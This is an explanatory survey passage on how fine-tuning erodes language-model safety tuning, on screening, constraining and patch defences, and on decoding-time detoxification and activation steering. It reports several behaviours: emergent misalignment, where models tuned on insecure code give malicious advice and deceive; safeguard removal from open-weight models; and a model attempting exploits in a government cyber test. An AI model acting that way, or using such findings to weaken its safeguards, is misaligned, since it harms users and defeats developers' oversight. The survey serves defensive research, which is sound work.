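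A simplified case shows how harmless examples could weaken those refusals. Suppose that a model given a dangerous request has two likely first tokens, "I" (as in "I cannot help with that") and "Sure". If the score for "I" is higher than the score for "Sure" by *g*, the probability of a refusal is $\sigma(g)$, where σ is the function the Bradley-Terry model uses to convert a score difference into a probability.

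At *g* = 5, the model refuses 99.3% of the time. A customer's dataset has many helpful answers and probably no refusals, so training on it may raise the score of "Sure" for every kind of request. If this lowers *g* from 5 to 1, the model refuses only 73% of the time, even though no example mentioned anything dangerous. A model that started at *g* = 9 would still refuse 99.3% of the time after the same drop. The same dataset could therefore make one model refuse much less often and have little apparent effect on another.

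### More toxic after harmless tuning

Qi, Zeng and colleagues demonstrated this erosion in 2023 by fine-tuning safety-trained models, including Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5, on ordinary data such as Alpaca and Dolly, two popular collections of everyday instructions and answers. The models became more likely to comply with harmful requests, although nobody had intended this. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 follow-up, which found that a small part of the data causes most of the loss of safety. After training on 100 of the most damaging harmless examples, a model complied with more than 70% of harmful requests, compared with 13% after training on 100 random ones.

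Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) measured how fine-tuning on harmless data affects models' use of offensive language in *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*. They trained six small, already tuned models from Google, Meta and Microsoft for one pass each over Dolly's roughly 15,000 examples. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which takes less compute than full fine-tuning because it freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones.

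Each model then continued 2,400 prompts. Of these, 1,000 were chosen at random from RealToxicityPrompts, 1,000 came from the same collection and had high scores for severe toxicity, and 400 concerned race, age, gender or religion. The table shows the share of continuations that a hate speech classifier labeled toxic.

| Model | Base model | Developer's tuned version | After tuning on Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|
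| Llama 2 7B | 9.2% | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.8% | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| Gemma 2B | 5.0% | 1.1% | 8.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 6.6% | 0.6% | 6.0% |
| Phi-3 mini | Not public | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Phi-3.5 mini | Not public | 3.9% | 6.4% |

Five of the six models produced more toxic output after further training, and Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 2B lost most of the reduction in toxicity that their developers' tuning had achieved. Many of the prompts were chosen to provoke toxic output, so the measured rates are a poor guide to ordinary use.

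The researchers also tested 12 popular variants of these models that other people had shared online. A version of Gemma 2B for customer support gave toxic responses 2.4% of the time, compared with 1.1% for the original, and one Phi-3 variant reached 10%. On the harshest prompts, a version of Llama 3.1 tuned for German was less toxic than the original, and one tuned for Chinese was more toxic. None of the variants came with published safety results, so people downloading one had no way of knowing whether it was more or less toxic than the original.

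### One dataset, very different damage

Helping with a crime is a more serious failure than producing toxic language. *DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested for it by fine-tuning three models on 10,000 examples from Alpaca or Dolly, then giving them directly harmful requests from the DirectHarm4 test set. The table shows how often another model classified the answers as harmful.

| Model | Before | After Alpaca | After Dolly |
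|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12.8% | 23.8% | 79.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.0% | 61.8% | 80.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.5% | 61.8% | 78.5% |

Zhang and colleagues say that Alpaca caused no obvious drop in the safety of Llama 3. That is generous, because harmful answers nearly doubled on this test and rose from 3.5% to 21.5% on another. But the contrast with the other two models is real, and it is surprising given that Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 are the same size and come from the same developer. A customer who tuned one version safely could not assume that the next would behave the same way. (The Qwen figure for Dolly needs some caution. It and the two scores beside it also appear in the paper as results for Llama 3 with a different method, which looks like a copying error.)

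The amount of data does not explain the pattern either. Tuning Llama 3 on random sets of only 1,000 Alpaca examples raised its rate of harmful answers to 36.8% on average, higher than the rate with 10,000 examples.

To find out what had changed inside Llama 3, the researchers looked at two directions in its internal state. One separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and the other separates compliant answers from refusals. After tuning on harmless data, the internal state still clearly distinguished the two kinds of request but had moved a long way towards compliance, so the model could still recognise a dangerous request but was more inclined to answer it. The most damaging training examples changed the model's predictions most at the start of an answer, where ordinary safety tuning also has most of its effect.

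The examples that pushed the model furthest towards compliance were mostly brainstorming tasks and open questions with long answers, such as one asking for views on parenting. Most were harmless, but one advised a child on faking a fever to stay home from school. Classification tasks and questions about a supplied passage did the least damage. When the researchers trained Llama 3 on the 1,000 lowest-risk Dolly examples, its rate of harmful answers fell to 2%, well below its starting rate.

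### The pull of pretraining

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) offers a more general explanation. It proposes that tuned models are "elastic", meaning that further training tends to return them to the behaviour they learned in pretraining.

Ji and colleagues treat a language model as a program for compressing text. A token that the model predicts with probability *p* takes about $-\log_2 p$ bits to store, so a token with a probability of one half takes 1 bit and one with a probability of one in a thousand takes about 10. Lowering the training loss is therefore the same as making the compressed file smaller. If one model of limited size has to compress the pretraining text $D_1$, the much smaller safety-tuning data $D_2$, and a customer's even smaller dataset $D_3$, the total shrinks most when the model compresses the largest dataset best. They compare this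 to a region that invests in its big city before its villages.

Let $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ measure how badly the model compresses the first two datasets, after adjusting for their different scales. The theorem says that as the customer's data grows, both get worse, at rates related by

$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl}=\Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right),\qquad l=\frac{|D_3|}{|D_2|},\quad k=\frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|}$$

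where Θ means "of the same order as". If a developer pretrained a model on 6 trillion tokens and tuned it on 6 billion, *k* would be 1,000, and the model's fit to the tuning data would deteriorate roughly a thousand times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data. The paper likens the datasets to two springs joined end to end. The same force acts on both, but the stiffer one stretches less, and a larger dataset is like a stiffer spring.

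The theorem depends on an assumption about how probability is spread over possible texts, which the researchers call their main theoretical limitation. It also describes a model trained on all three datasets together. In practice, models are trained on them one after another, and the most recent data may have more influence than its size suggests. The theorem is therefore better read as a reason to expect safety tuning to weaken first than as a prediction of how fast it will weaken.

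The experiments fit the theory fairly well. In one, the researchers saved three successive versions of a model during fine-tuning and tried to turn each into another by training it on the other's answers. Training a later version towards an earlier one, closer to the pretrained model, gave a lower training loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, though sometimes by a tiny margin (0.1719 against 0.1721).

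In another experiment, the researchers tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers, then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe answers started out safer, but their safety declined faster and they ended up less safe. After a sharp initial drop, the decline levelled off, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the model was back near its pretrained state. The effect was stronger in larger models and models with more pretraining.

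That second experiment used data chosen to oppose the safety tuning, so it does not show that *harmless* data pulls a model back towards its base model. The toxicity results offer a rough check. If tuning on Dolly only undid the developers' work, each model's toxicity should have moved towards that of its own base model. This happened with Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 2B. But Gemma 2B rose from 1.1% to 8.8%, well above its base model's 5.0%, and Llama 2 moved slightly away from its base model's rate.

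Hawkins and colleagues also suggest that models may pick up the style of the new data and so end up alike. The six models started between 0.6% and 6.3% and finished between 5.8% and 8.8%, which fits that idea. But the base models were fairly similar too, so these numbers aren't enough to settle the question.

### Insecure code and unrelated questions

Harmless tuning makes a model more compliant. Tuning on insecure code can have broader effects, which Betley and colleagues called emergent misalignment in 2025. They fine-tuned safety-trained models on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws the user had not asked for. The models then wrote insecure code, but they also gave malicious advice and behaved deceptively when asked about topics unrelated to programming. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

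Control models trained on secure code did not develop this misbehaviour, and neither did those trained on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching. The flaws alone were therefore not enough to cause it. It seems to have depended on what the answers implied about whoever wrote them, since secretly adding a vulnerability to someone's program is malicious and supplying one for a lesson is not. Inoculation prompting seems to work in a similar way, by giving the model permission to cheat.

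Most later explanations hold that the model learns to play a bad character as well as to write bad code. Wang and colleagues found internal "misaligned persona" features whose activity predicts the misbehaviour and can switch it on or off. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) isolates such features by comparing a misaligned model with one tuned on harmless data from the same field. This excludes changes caused only by the subject matter, since they appear in both models. The study then traced the features to pretraining documents. Those laid out as instructions and responses, or phrased like a model's own output, appeared to matter most.

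Soligo and colleagues found that different kinds of narrow tuning lead to nearly the same direction in a model's internal state. They argue that learning to behave badly in general is a more stable solution than learning to behave badly on one task only, and fits the training data better. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) adds that the relevant part of the internal state can be found before the model is tuned on bad data. If so, the model acquires the bad character during pretraining, and tuning on insecure code only brings it out.

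In October 2026, Reddy and colleagues used gradients, which show how training on an example would change a model's weights, to look for a link between the insecure code and the misbehaviour. They collected harmful answers from two misaligned models and compared their gradients with those of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure coding examples. They measured the chance that a random insecure example's gradient is more similar to those of the harmful answers than a random secure example's is. A value of 0.5 means no link.

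| Model | Before tuning on insecure code | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.431 | 0.865 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 0.552 | 0.604 |

The link is strong in the tuned Mistral model, where insecure code and a sexist remark, for example, push the weights in similar directions despite having nothing obvious in common. The link for Qwen is weak, and it reversed (0.247) when the researchers used Qwen's gradients to compare the code with Mistral's harmful answers. The link appears only after tuning, so a developer could not have used this test on the original models to predict that the code would be dangerous.

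### Screening the training data

The simplest precaution is to test a model's safety again after tuning it, which Hawkins and colleagues recommend to anyone who tunes or downloads a model. If the model fails, the provider of a fine-tuning service can try to remove the training examples responsible. Filters for harmful content work poorly here because those examples may not contain any.

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GradShield*, score each example by its likely effect on the model instead:

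1. The provider tunes the model on all the customer's data and runs a safety test. If the model passes, nothing more is needed.
2. If it fails, the provider goes back to the original model and gives it a harmful request. The safety score *S* is the score of the token "I" minus that of "Sure".
3. For each example, the provider computes
$$\text{harm}(x)=g\big(\nabla_\theta L(x)\big)\cdot\nabla_\theta S$$
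where *L* is the training loss and *g* stands for whatever the training algorithm does to a gradient before using it. Training moves the weights in the direction $-g(\nabla_\theta L)$, so a high value means that the example would lower *S*.
4. The provider fits a statistical distribution to these values, removes the examples above a cut-off, and tunes the original model again.
5. If the new model is still unsafe or has become bad at its task, the provider adjusts the cut-off and repeats the process, and eventually rejects the job.

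The main tests used 1,000 dialogue summaries mixed with 100 bad examples. When the bad examples were openly harmful, Llama 3.1 8B complied with 98% of harmful requests after ordinary tuning and 1% after screening. When they looked innocuous, screening cut compliance from 75% to 1%, compared with 29% using a filter from OpenAI and 53% using Meta's Llama Guard. The model summarised dialogues about as well as before. Scoring the examples took roughly as long as one pass of training.

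The method assumes that the safety test is reliable, and it does not cover data that hides bad behaviour behind a trigger or a code. The original model must also be safe, because a damaged one cannot distinguish good examples from bad. Most of the tests deliberately added bad data, so they are weaker evidence of how the method would work for a customer whose data is entirely harmless.

DataShield was built for that harder case. It measures how far each example would move the model along the compliance direction, removes the fifth that would move it furthest, and trains on the rest. With Alpaca, this reduced harmful answers from 61.8% to 32.5% for Llama 3.1 and to 26.8% for Qwen. With Dolly, all three models still gave harmful answers to 47% to 60% of the requests. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a model tuned on filtered data can remain much less safe than the original. The method also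 needs access to the model's internals, and it tends to remove long answers to open questions, which may be what a customer wants the model to learn.

Reddy and colleagues screened a much larger dataset, Tulu 3, with 939,343 examples. They removed the 20% whose gradients most resembled those of unsafe answers. The success rate of an automated attack fell from 47.7% to 37% for a small Qwen model, from 38% to 30% for Llama and from 48% to 41% for Olmo. (The "22%" in the paper's abstract is the relative reduction for Qwen.) The benefit for Llama disappeared when they removed 40%. Removing the 20% that another model judged least safe hardly helped.

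Reddy and colleagues' filter tended to remove simple, direct tasks and failed attempts to run code, while DataShield's flagged long, open-ended answers. The two filters used different data and scores, and Reddy and colleagues call their patterns only suggestive. For now, there seems to be no rule of thumb a customer could use to spot the risky examples by reading them.

### Constraining the training and repairing the result

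A provider can also limit how much training changes the weights, without changing the data. Some methods freeze the weights that seem most important for safety, and others keep the tuned model close to the original. Training fewer weights is not enough by itself. Safety still collapsed in the tests on Dolly and Alpaca, even though they used LoRA, which freezes all the original weights.

In *TRACE*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) tested a constraining method called SPF on two models and six wholly or partly harmful datasets. Between 0% and 20% of the resulting answers were safe, about the same as with no defence. This is a harsh test, run by researchers with a competing method, and it does not show that constraints fail when the data is harmless.

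Their own method repairs the model afterwards:

1. The provider takes its safe model and trains it briefly on a mixture of harmful and ordinary examples, as a malicious customer might.
2. It freezes the damaged model and trains a small set of extra weights, the patch, so that the two together refuse harmful requests and still do ordinary tasks.
3. It repeats both steps many times, so the patch has to work on models with more and more damage.
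4. It adds the finished patch to every customer's model. If φ is the patch, the deployed weights are
$$\theta_{\text{deployed}}=\theta_{\text{customer}}+\varphi$$

With the patch, 94% to 100% of answers were safe across the 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with 1% to 20% without it. Performance on the customers' tasks changed by at most 1.7 percentage points. Preparing the patch took about 20 minutes per base model, and adding it took less than half a second per customer. The repetition in step 3 was essential. Only 16% of answers were safe with a patch trained only on the undamaged model, and 9% with one trained only on the final, most damaged version.

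Li and colleagues tested only two models, both with 8 or 9 billion parameters. They say that the patch restores refusals of clearly harmful requests but not the original model's handling of ambiguous ones, and they leave excessive refusal to later work. They also did not test the patch against customers who try to defeat it. For customers whose data is entirely harmless, they report only task performance, so the weakening of safety tuning that Qi, Zeng and colleagues first described remains largely untested here.

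### When the weights are public

All three kinds of defence need a provider that controls the training and serves the finished model. A company that offers fine-tuning on its own servers can screen the data, run safety tests and add a patch that the customer never sees. With an open-weight model, the user does the training and can skip all these steps. Users can also remove the model's safeguards, and the developer can't recall the released copies.

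Sometimes a model has little safety tuning for further training to remove. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a joint test by the British and American government institutes for AI security and standards. In the test, Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to write exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws, or from carrying out simulated attacks. The institutes published the assessment on 23 July 2026, a week after the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched the model and days before the company planned to release the weights.

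How much this matters depends on what the model can do. Kimi K3 never achieved full control using any of 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in Chrome, while the most capable models did so for 20 on average. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models and 11 for GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model in this area. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it can attack small, poorly defended networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. The simulated network had no active defenders and was deliberately built with a way in, so real networks would usually be harder to attack.

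The institutes tested the American models without the safeguards used in the public versions, so the results compare capability. For an open-weight model like Kimi K3, a capability test is a better guide to the risk than a test of how often the model refuses. A developer that finds the result unacceptable has to act before release, by withholding the weights or training a model that lacks the dangerous ability.

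## Steering the output as the model generates it

Further training can weaken safeguards stored in a model's weights. Other methods leave the weights unchanged and steer the output each time the model generates text. Operators can add these controls to a finished system, adjust their strength, and turn them off for tasks that don't need them. Researchers developed most of the early ones to reduce toxic output from GPT-2, which had no safety tuning.

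### Word lists

The simplest method bans words. Before the program picks a token, it sets the probability of any listed word to zero and rescales the other probabilities to add up to one. Gehman and colleagues tried this on GPT-2 with a public list of slurs and swearwords. On non-toxic prompts, the chance that at least one of 25 continuations was toxic fell only from 0.48 to 0.43.

A ban guarantees that the listed words never appear, but plenty of abuse uses ordinary words that could not go on a list. *DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a sentence that begins "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed". If the next word is "her", the sentence is heading towards violence, but if it is "his", he may only be reaching for his coat.

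Gehman and colleagues also tried a milder version, which learns from labelled text how toxic each token tends to be and raises the scores of the less toxic ones. This lowered the figure to 0.39. But each token gets the same adjustment in every sentence, so "her" is adjusted no differently in a threatening sentence than in a harmless one.

### Reweighting tokens with a classifier

A classifier that reads the sentence so far can judge each candidate token in context. Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, combine such a classifier with the language model by Bayes' rule. If *a* is the attribute the developer wants, such as politeness, then

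$$P(x_i \mid x_{1:i-1},a)\;\propto\; P(x_i \mid x_{1:i-1})\;P(a \mid x_{1:i})$$

For each candidate token, the program multiplies the model's ordinary probability for that token by the classifier's estimated probability that the text will have the attribute if that token comes next. It then rescales the results.

Suppose the model gives a harmful token a probability of 0.62 and a harmless one 0.38. The classifier estimates that the text has a 20% chance of ending up clean after the harmful token and a 90% chance after the harmless one. Multiplying each token's probability by its chance of a clean result gives 0.124 and 0.342, which become 0.27 and 0.73 when rescaled to sum to 1.

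The classifier predicts whether the finished text will have the desired attribute. To train it, Yang and Klein cut each labelled example after every token and gave each fragment the label of the whole text. This lets the method take some account of what must come later. When completing a couplet that had to rhyme with "fear", it generated "pretty" first, which left room for "clear" as the tenth syllable. The method satisfied the metre, rhyme and punctuation requirements for 44% of 154 opening lines from Shakespeare, compared with 21% for a fine-tuned version of the same model. Yang and Klein warn that it can't guarantee the desired attribute, because the classifier is only an approximation and the program considers only the 200 most likely tokens.

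An ordinary classifier has to read the text again for every candidate, which means tens of thousands of passes per step to cover a whole vocabulary. Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, reduce this to two. They train a small language model with control codes, as CTRL's developers did, using one code for wanted text (*c*) and one for unwanted text ($\bar c$). Running the small model once with each code gives the probability of every possible next token under both, and Bayes' rule turns these into a classification:

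$$P(c\mid x_{1:t})=\frac{P(c)\,P(x_{1:t}\mid c)}{P(c)\,P(x_{1:t}\mid c)+P(\bar c)\,P(x_{1:t}\mid \bar c)}$$

If the two codes were equally plausible so far and the next token is four times as likely under the wanted code as under the other, the estimated probability of the wanted code is 0.8. To strengthen the effect of this estimate, the program raises it to a power greater than one, then multiplies the result by the main model's probability for that token. Anything the two codes have in common cancels out, so a small model trained on film reviews can make other text more positive without turning it into a film review. With a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2, generation took 0.095 seconds per token with the method and 0.060 seconds without it.

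### Experts and anti-experts

DExperts compares two small language models without computing a classification at all. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned an "expert" on about 1.4 million online comments that no annotator had called toxic, and an "anti-expert" on about 160,000 that at least half the annotators had. At each step, the main model and both small ones score every token, and the program samples from

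$$\tilde p=\text{softmax}\big(z+\alpha(z^+-z^-)\big)$$

where *z*, $z^+$ and $z^-$ are the scores from the main model, the expert and the anti-expert, and α is the strength of the control. A token gains if the expert likes it more than the anti-expert does, and loses if the reverse is true.

For example, the main model might score a harmful token at 2.0 and a harmless one at 1.5. The expert's score minus the anti-expert's is −1 for the harmful token and +1 for the harmless one.

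| Strength α | Harmful token's score | Harmless token's score | Probability of harmful token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.0 | 3.5 | 0.03 |

Each unit of strength moves the two scores apart by 2, which divides the odds of the harmful token by $e^2$, or about 7.4. The probability gets small quickly but never reaches zero. Written in terms of probabilities, the rule is

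$$\tilde p\;\propto\; p\left(\frac{p^+}{p^-}\right)^{\alpha}$$

This has the same form as the best solution to the penalised objective in preference tuning, where the tuned probability is the reference probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$. Here the reward is the logarithm of $p^+/p^-$, and α takes the place of 1/β. DExperts therefore reweights single tokens in much the same way that preference tuning reweights whole answers. *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Self-Detoxifiers* (Ko, Chen and colleagues, 2024) derives a decoding rule, SASA, from an objective of this kind. SASA's reward for a token depends on how far the text would be from the toxic region of the model's own internal state after adding that token, so it needs no second model.

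The anti-expert needs little data or training time. With one trained for three minutes on about 650 toxic comments, DExperts reduced toxicity roughly as much as GeDi did. Liu and colleagues also applied DExperts to a small version of GPT-3 that they could access only through OpenAI's API, which returned the probabilities of the 100 most likely tokens. The chance of at least one toxic output in 25 continuations fell from 0.515 to 0.111.

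### Changing the model's memory of the text

The methods so far change scores that the model has already computed. Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, intervene earlier, while the model is computing them. Their method, PPLM, alters the intermediate results that the model stores for each earlier token and consults when it predicts the next one. For every new token:

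1. The model processes the text so far, and a small classifier attached to its internal state estimates the probability of the wanted attribute *a*.
2. The program computes how that probability would change if the stored results *H* changed, and nudges them in the direction that raises it. It repeats this 3 to 10 times, adding each nudge to a running total:
$$\Delta H \leftarrow \Delta H+\alpha\,\frac{\nabla\log p(a\mid H+\Delta H)}{\lVert\nabla\log p(a\mid H+\Delta H)\rVert^{\gamma}}$$
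Here α is the step size and γ controls how far the size of the gradient affects the step.
3. The model predicts the next token from the altered results.

Without constraints, these updates soon produce nonsense that satisfies the classifier. To prevent this, PPLM penalises KL divergence from the unaltered model's predictions and samples from a blend of the altered and unaltered distributions, with most of the weight on the altered one.

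The classifier can be tiny, with about 1,000 parameters per attribute, but PPLM is slow because it makes repeated passes through the main model. Gehman and colleagues measured 14 seconds per continuation, compared with 0.2 seconds for plain GPT-2.

### Choosing among finished answers

Dathathri and colleagues also used their classifier in a simpler way. They generated several passages, discarded repetitive ones and kept the one with the best score. This method, now usually called best-of-*N* sampling, works with any model because it needs only the finished text.

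If each answer is harmful with probability *p*, independently of the others, and the scorer never makes a mistake, a harmful answer gets through only when all *N* are harmful, which happens with probability $p^N$. With four answers, that probability is 0.01% when *p* = 0.1 and 66% when *p* = 0.9, so the method helps least with the prompts most likely to produce harmful answers. Real scorers make mistakes, and picking the top-scoring answer favours any answer the scorer overrates. Generating *N* answers also takes about *N* times as much computation as generating one.

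### The comparison on GPT-2

In 2020, Gehman and colleagues published an early comparison of several remedies on the same prompts. The table shows the chance of at least one toxic continuation.

| Treatment | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.48 | 0.88 |
| Training with toxicity labels, then prompting with the "non-toxic" label | 0.44 | 0.84 |
| Word list | 0.43 | 0.81 |
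| Fixed adjustment for each token | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| Further training on clean text | 0.23 | 0.59 |
| PPLM | 0.17 | 0.49 |

PPLM seems to win, but it was so slow that the researchers drew only 10 continuations per prompt instead of 25. If every continuation carried the same risk, a chance of 0.17 in 10 would become

$$1-(1-0.17)^{2.5}=0.37$$

in 25. Some prompts are riskier than others, which makes the true figure lower than this, so it should lie somewhere between 0.17 and 0.37. Further training on clean text, at 0.23, may have worked better. That treatment changes the weights, and it used about 150,000 documents.

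Liu and colleagues repeated part of the comparison on a larger GPT-2, using 10,000 non-toxic prompts. They also measured perplexity, which is *e* raised to a separate model's average loss on the text. Higher perplexity usually means less natural writing.

| Treatment | Chance of toxic output | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.520 | 25 |
| PPLM | 0.518 | 33 |
| Further training on clean text | 0.360 | 31 |
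| GeDi | 0.217 | 60 |
| DExperts | 0.128 | 32 |

In Liu and colleagues' comparison, PPLM made almost no difference to toxicity. This may not be a fair test, because they had to retrain its classifier for the larger model and tested it on only 1,000 prompts due to the computation required. GeDi reduced toxicity a lot but more than doubled perplexity. DExperts did best, though human judges saw a smaller benefit. They rated its text less toxic than GPT-2's only 10 percentage points more often than they rated it more toxic. The difference was small partly because the judges compared single continuations, most of which were probably harmless under either model.

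In the 2020 study, no treatment was reliable on every prompt. Every model, treated or untreated, produced at least one extremely toxic continuation for each of the same 327 prompts.

### Detoxification in 2026

*Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* reran several of these methods on GPT-2 with 1,199 especially provocative prompts. It used a temperature of 0.1, which means dividing every score by 0.1 before applying the softmax. In the DExperts example, this widens the gap between the untreated scores from 0.5 to 5 and raises the harmful token's probability from 0.62 to 0.99.

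| Treatment | Prompts with toxic output in three tries | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.9% | 4.1 |
| SASA, strongest setting | 62.1% | 4.2 |
| DExperts | 56.2% | 4.2 |
| GeDi | 25.0% | 7.5 |
| RAD, strongest setting | 4.6% | 7.2 |
| TIDE, the paper's own method | 0.3% | 5.5 |

RAD uses a reward model to score the text so far and adjusts the probabilities of the most likely tokens. In Ko and colleagues' own tests, SASA produced slightly less toxic text than RAD. The new paper attributes SASA's failure to the low temperature, because SASA's small adjustments can no longer change which token is most likely. A developer who chose a method based on the older results could therefore get almost no protection at a different setting.

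TIDE changes the prompt's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent its tokens inside the network. It adds random noise to them several times, lets the model complete each version, and scores the completions for toxicity. It uses the differences in score to estimate which way to move the embeddings, moves them, and repeats the process until a completion scores below 0.5. The changes are small enough that the embeddings still decode to the same words.

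The 0.3% is less impressive than it looks because TIDE keeps trying until Perspective API approves the text, and the study then grades the result with the same API. TIDE also did better than the other methods on a different scorer, which is better evidence. It took up to nine seconds, compared with about one for RAD. The study tested only untuned models, so it doesn't show how much the methods would add to a model with safety tuning. Another drawback of these methods is that they intervene at every token. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) steers at a random selection of tokens instead.

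### Steering vectors

In activation steering, the program adds a fixed vector to the model's internal state as it writes. A common way to find the vector is the difference in means:

1. Collect texts that show the wanted behaviour and texts that do not.
2. Run both sets through the model and record its internal state at one chosen layer.
3. Subtract the average state for the second set from the average for the first, which gives a vector *v*.
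4. While the model writes, replace the state *h* at that layer with
$$h'=h+\alpha v$$

A positive α encourages the behaviour and a negative one suppresses it. According to *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026), Turner and colleagues computed such differences from opposing prompts in 2023, and Rimsky and colleagues averaged over many examples in 2024 to get a more stable direction. The addition takes very little computation. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a version that needs no extra passes through the network and works for models with up to 70 billion parameters, split across several processors.

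Persona vectors, which Anthropic introduced in 2025, apply the method to character traits. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the procedure extracts a vector automatically, using only a plain-language description of the trait. A developer can then subtract the vector to suppress a trait that fine-tuning accidentally introduced, or use it to monitor the trait's strength. Researchers later built ten such vectors, one for each end of the "Big Five" personality dimensions, and found that they could combine them.

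Directions can also come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to break the model's internal state into many features, most of them inactive at any one time. In May 2024 Anthropic amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, and the model mentioned the bridge in its answers.

### Steering compared with simply asking

A developer can also ask for a behavior in the prompt. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering, prompting and fine-tuning on 500 concepts and two Gemma 2 models. A judge model scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 on each of three criteria, which were expression of the concept, relevance to the user's instruction, and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer that scores 0 on any of them gets 0 overall.

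| Method | Average score (out of 2) |
|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a vector learned by training | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 |

Prompting clearly outperformed the other methods, and stronger steering made answers less relevant with every method. On this evidence, vectors are more useful for monitoring a model than for controlling it, because they were good at recognising concepts. Given a passage that contained a concept and one that did not, the difference-in-means vector ranked them correctly 94% of the time, slightly more often than a model prompted to judge them (93%).

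Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that the benchmark underestimated sparse autoencoders. When they used labelled examples to choose and name the features, the autoencoders scored close to LoRA, though that would still be well below prompting.

AxBench measured only two side effects, loss of relevance and loss of fluency. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) added tests of knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and refusal, and evaluated 23 methods. Some newer steering methods made the model express a concept more strongly than prompting did, but each of these also caused more side effects overall. On the smaller Gemma model, the steering method A-PSR raised the concept score by 1.31 points and lowered relevance by 0.48, compared with 0.96 and 0.11 for prompting.

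The damage also tended to grow when users wrote in languages other than English. With the difference in means, the concept appeared as strongly in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish as in English, but the loss of relevance rose from 0.27 to 0.61 and the loss of fluency from 0.26 to 0.58. A developer who checked only whether the concept appeared would have missed this added damage.

These benchmarks mostly measure how well a method can insert a topic or style, not how well it prevents harmful output. A developer concerned with safety might still have a reason to prefer a steering vector, because a user's prompt can contradict the company's instructions but can't remove the vector.

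### Side effects on other behaviour

Steering one behaviour can also change others. Suppose that a second behaviour depends on how far the model's internal state extends in some direction *u*. Steering by adding α*v* to the state shifts that behaviour by $\alpha\,(u\cdot v)$, which is zero only if *u* and *v* are at right angles. If both vectors have length 1 and $u\cdot v$ is 0.25, steering with α = 8 shifts the second behaviour by 2. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, criticise standard methods for treating all such shifts as equally harmful. They use statistics on how the model's internal state normally varies to choose the new state that does the least damage.

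In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured the spillover by steering three open-weight models and having a judge model score the answers for 67 behaviours on a four-point scale. Steering one behaviour significantly changed between 22 and 33 others on average, typically by 0.20 to 0.25 points. Much of this change followed a single pattern, in which the model became either more expansive or more terse.

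Similarity between vectors was a poor guide to which behaviours would change, explaining at most 23% of the variation in side effects. It is also the same whichever of the two behaviours is steered, while the actual effects often differ. Steering one model towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Ong and colleagues made better predictions by estimating how a change spreads through later layers. Before any steering, their method correctly predicted whether a major side effect would strengthen or weaken a behaviour in 68% to 78% of cases.

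Steering can weaken a model's refusals even when its purpose is harmless. Some researchers check for this by comparing a new steering vector with the model's refusal direction, but Ong and colleagues found that low similarity does not mean the vector is safe.

Keeping steering strength low limits the damage. In Anthropic's *Appendix to Evaluating Feature Steering*, which covers 29 features in Claude 3 Sonnet, accuracy on medical questions held up at strengths between −5 and 5. But the safe range depends on what the developer measures. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) used a group of ability tests to set limits, and found that steering within those limits could still damage abilities the tests didn't cover.

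### Harms with no telltale word or direction

These methods are unusually well suited to toxicity, because a few words often reveal it and labelled examples are plentiful. Dangerous instructions, however, may contain only ordinary words. A classifier that predicts from a partial answer whether the finished text will be dangerous could in principle detect them, but it would need training on dangerous answers. An anti-expert would be worse, because to suppress instructions for a weapon, the developer would first have to train a model that writes them well.

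Some behaviours also have no usable direction. Of the 67 that Ong and colleagues studied, 15 could not be steered reliably in either Gemma model, and 20 could not be in Qwen2.5. Steering also affected safety-related behaviours quite differently in the two model families, so a developer can't assume results from one will carry over to the other.

### Access and use in products

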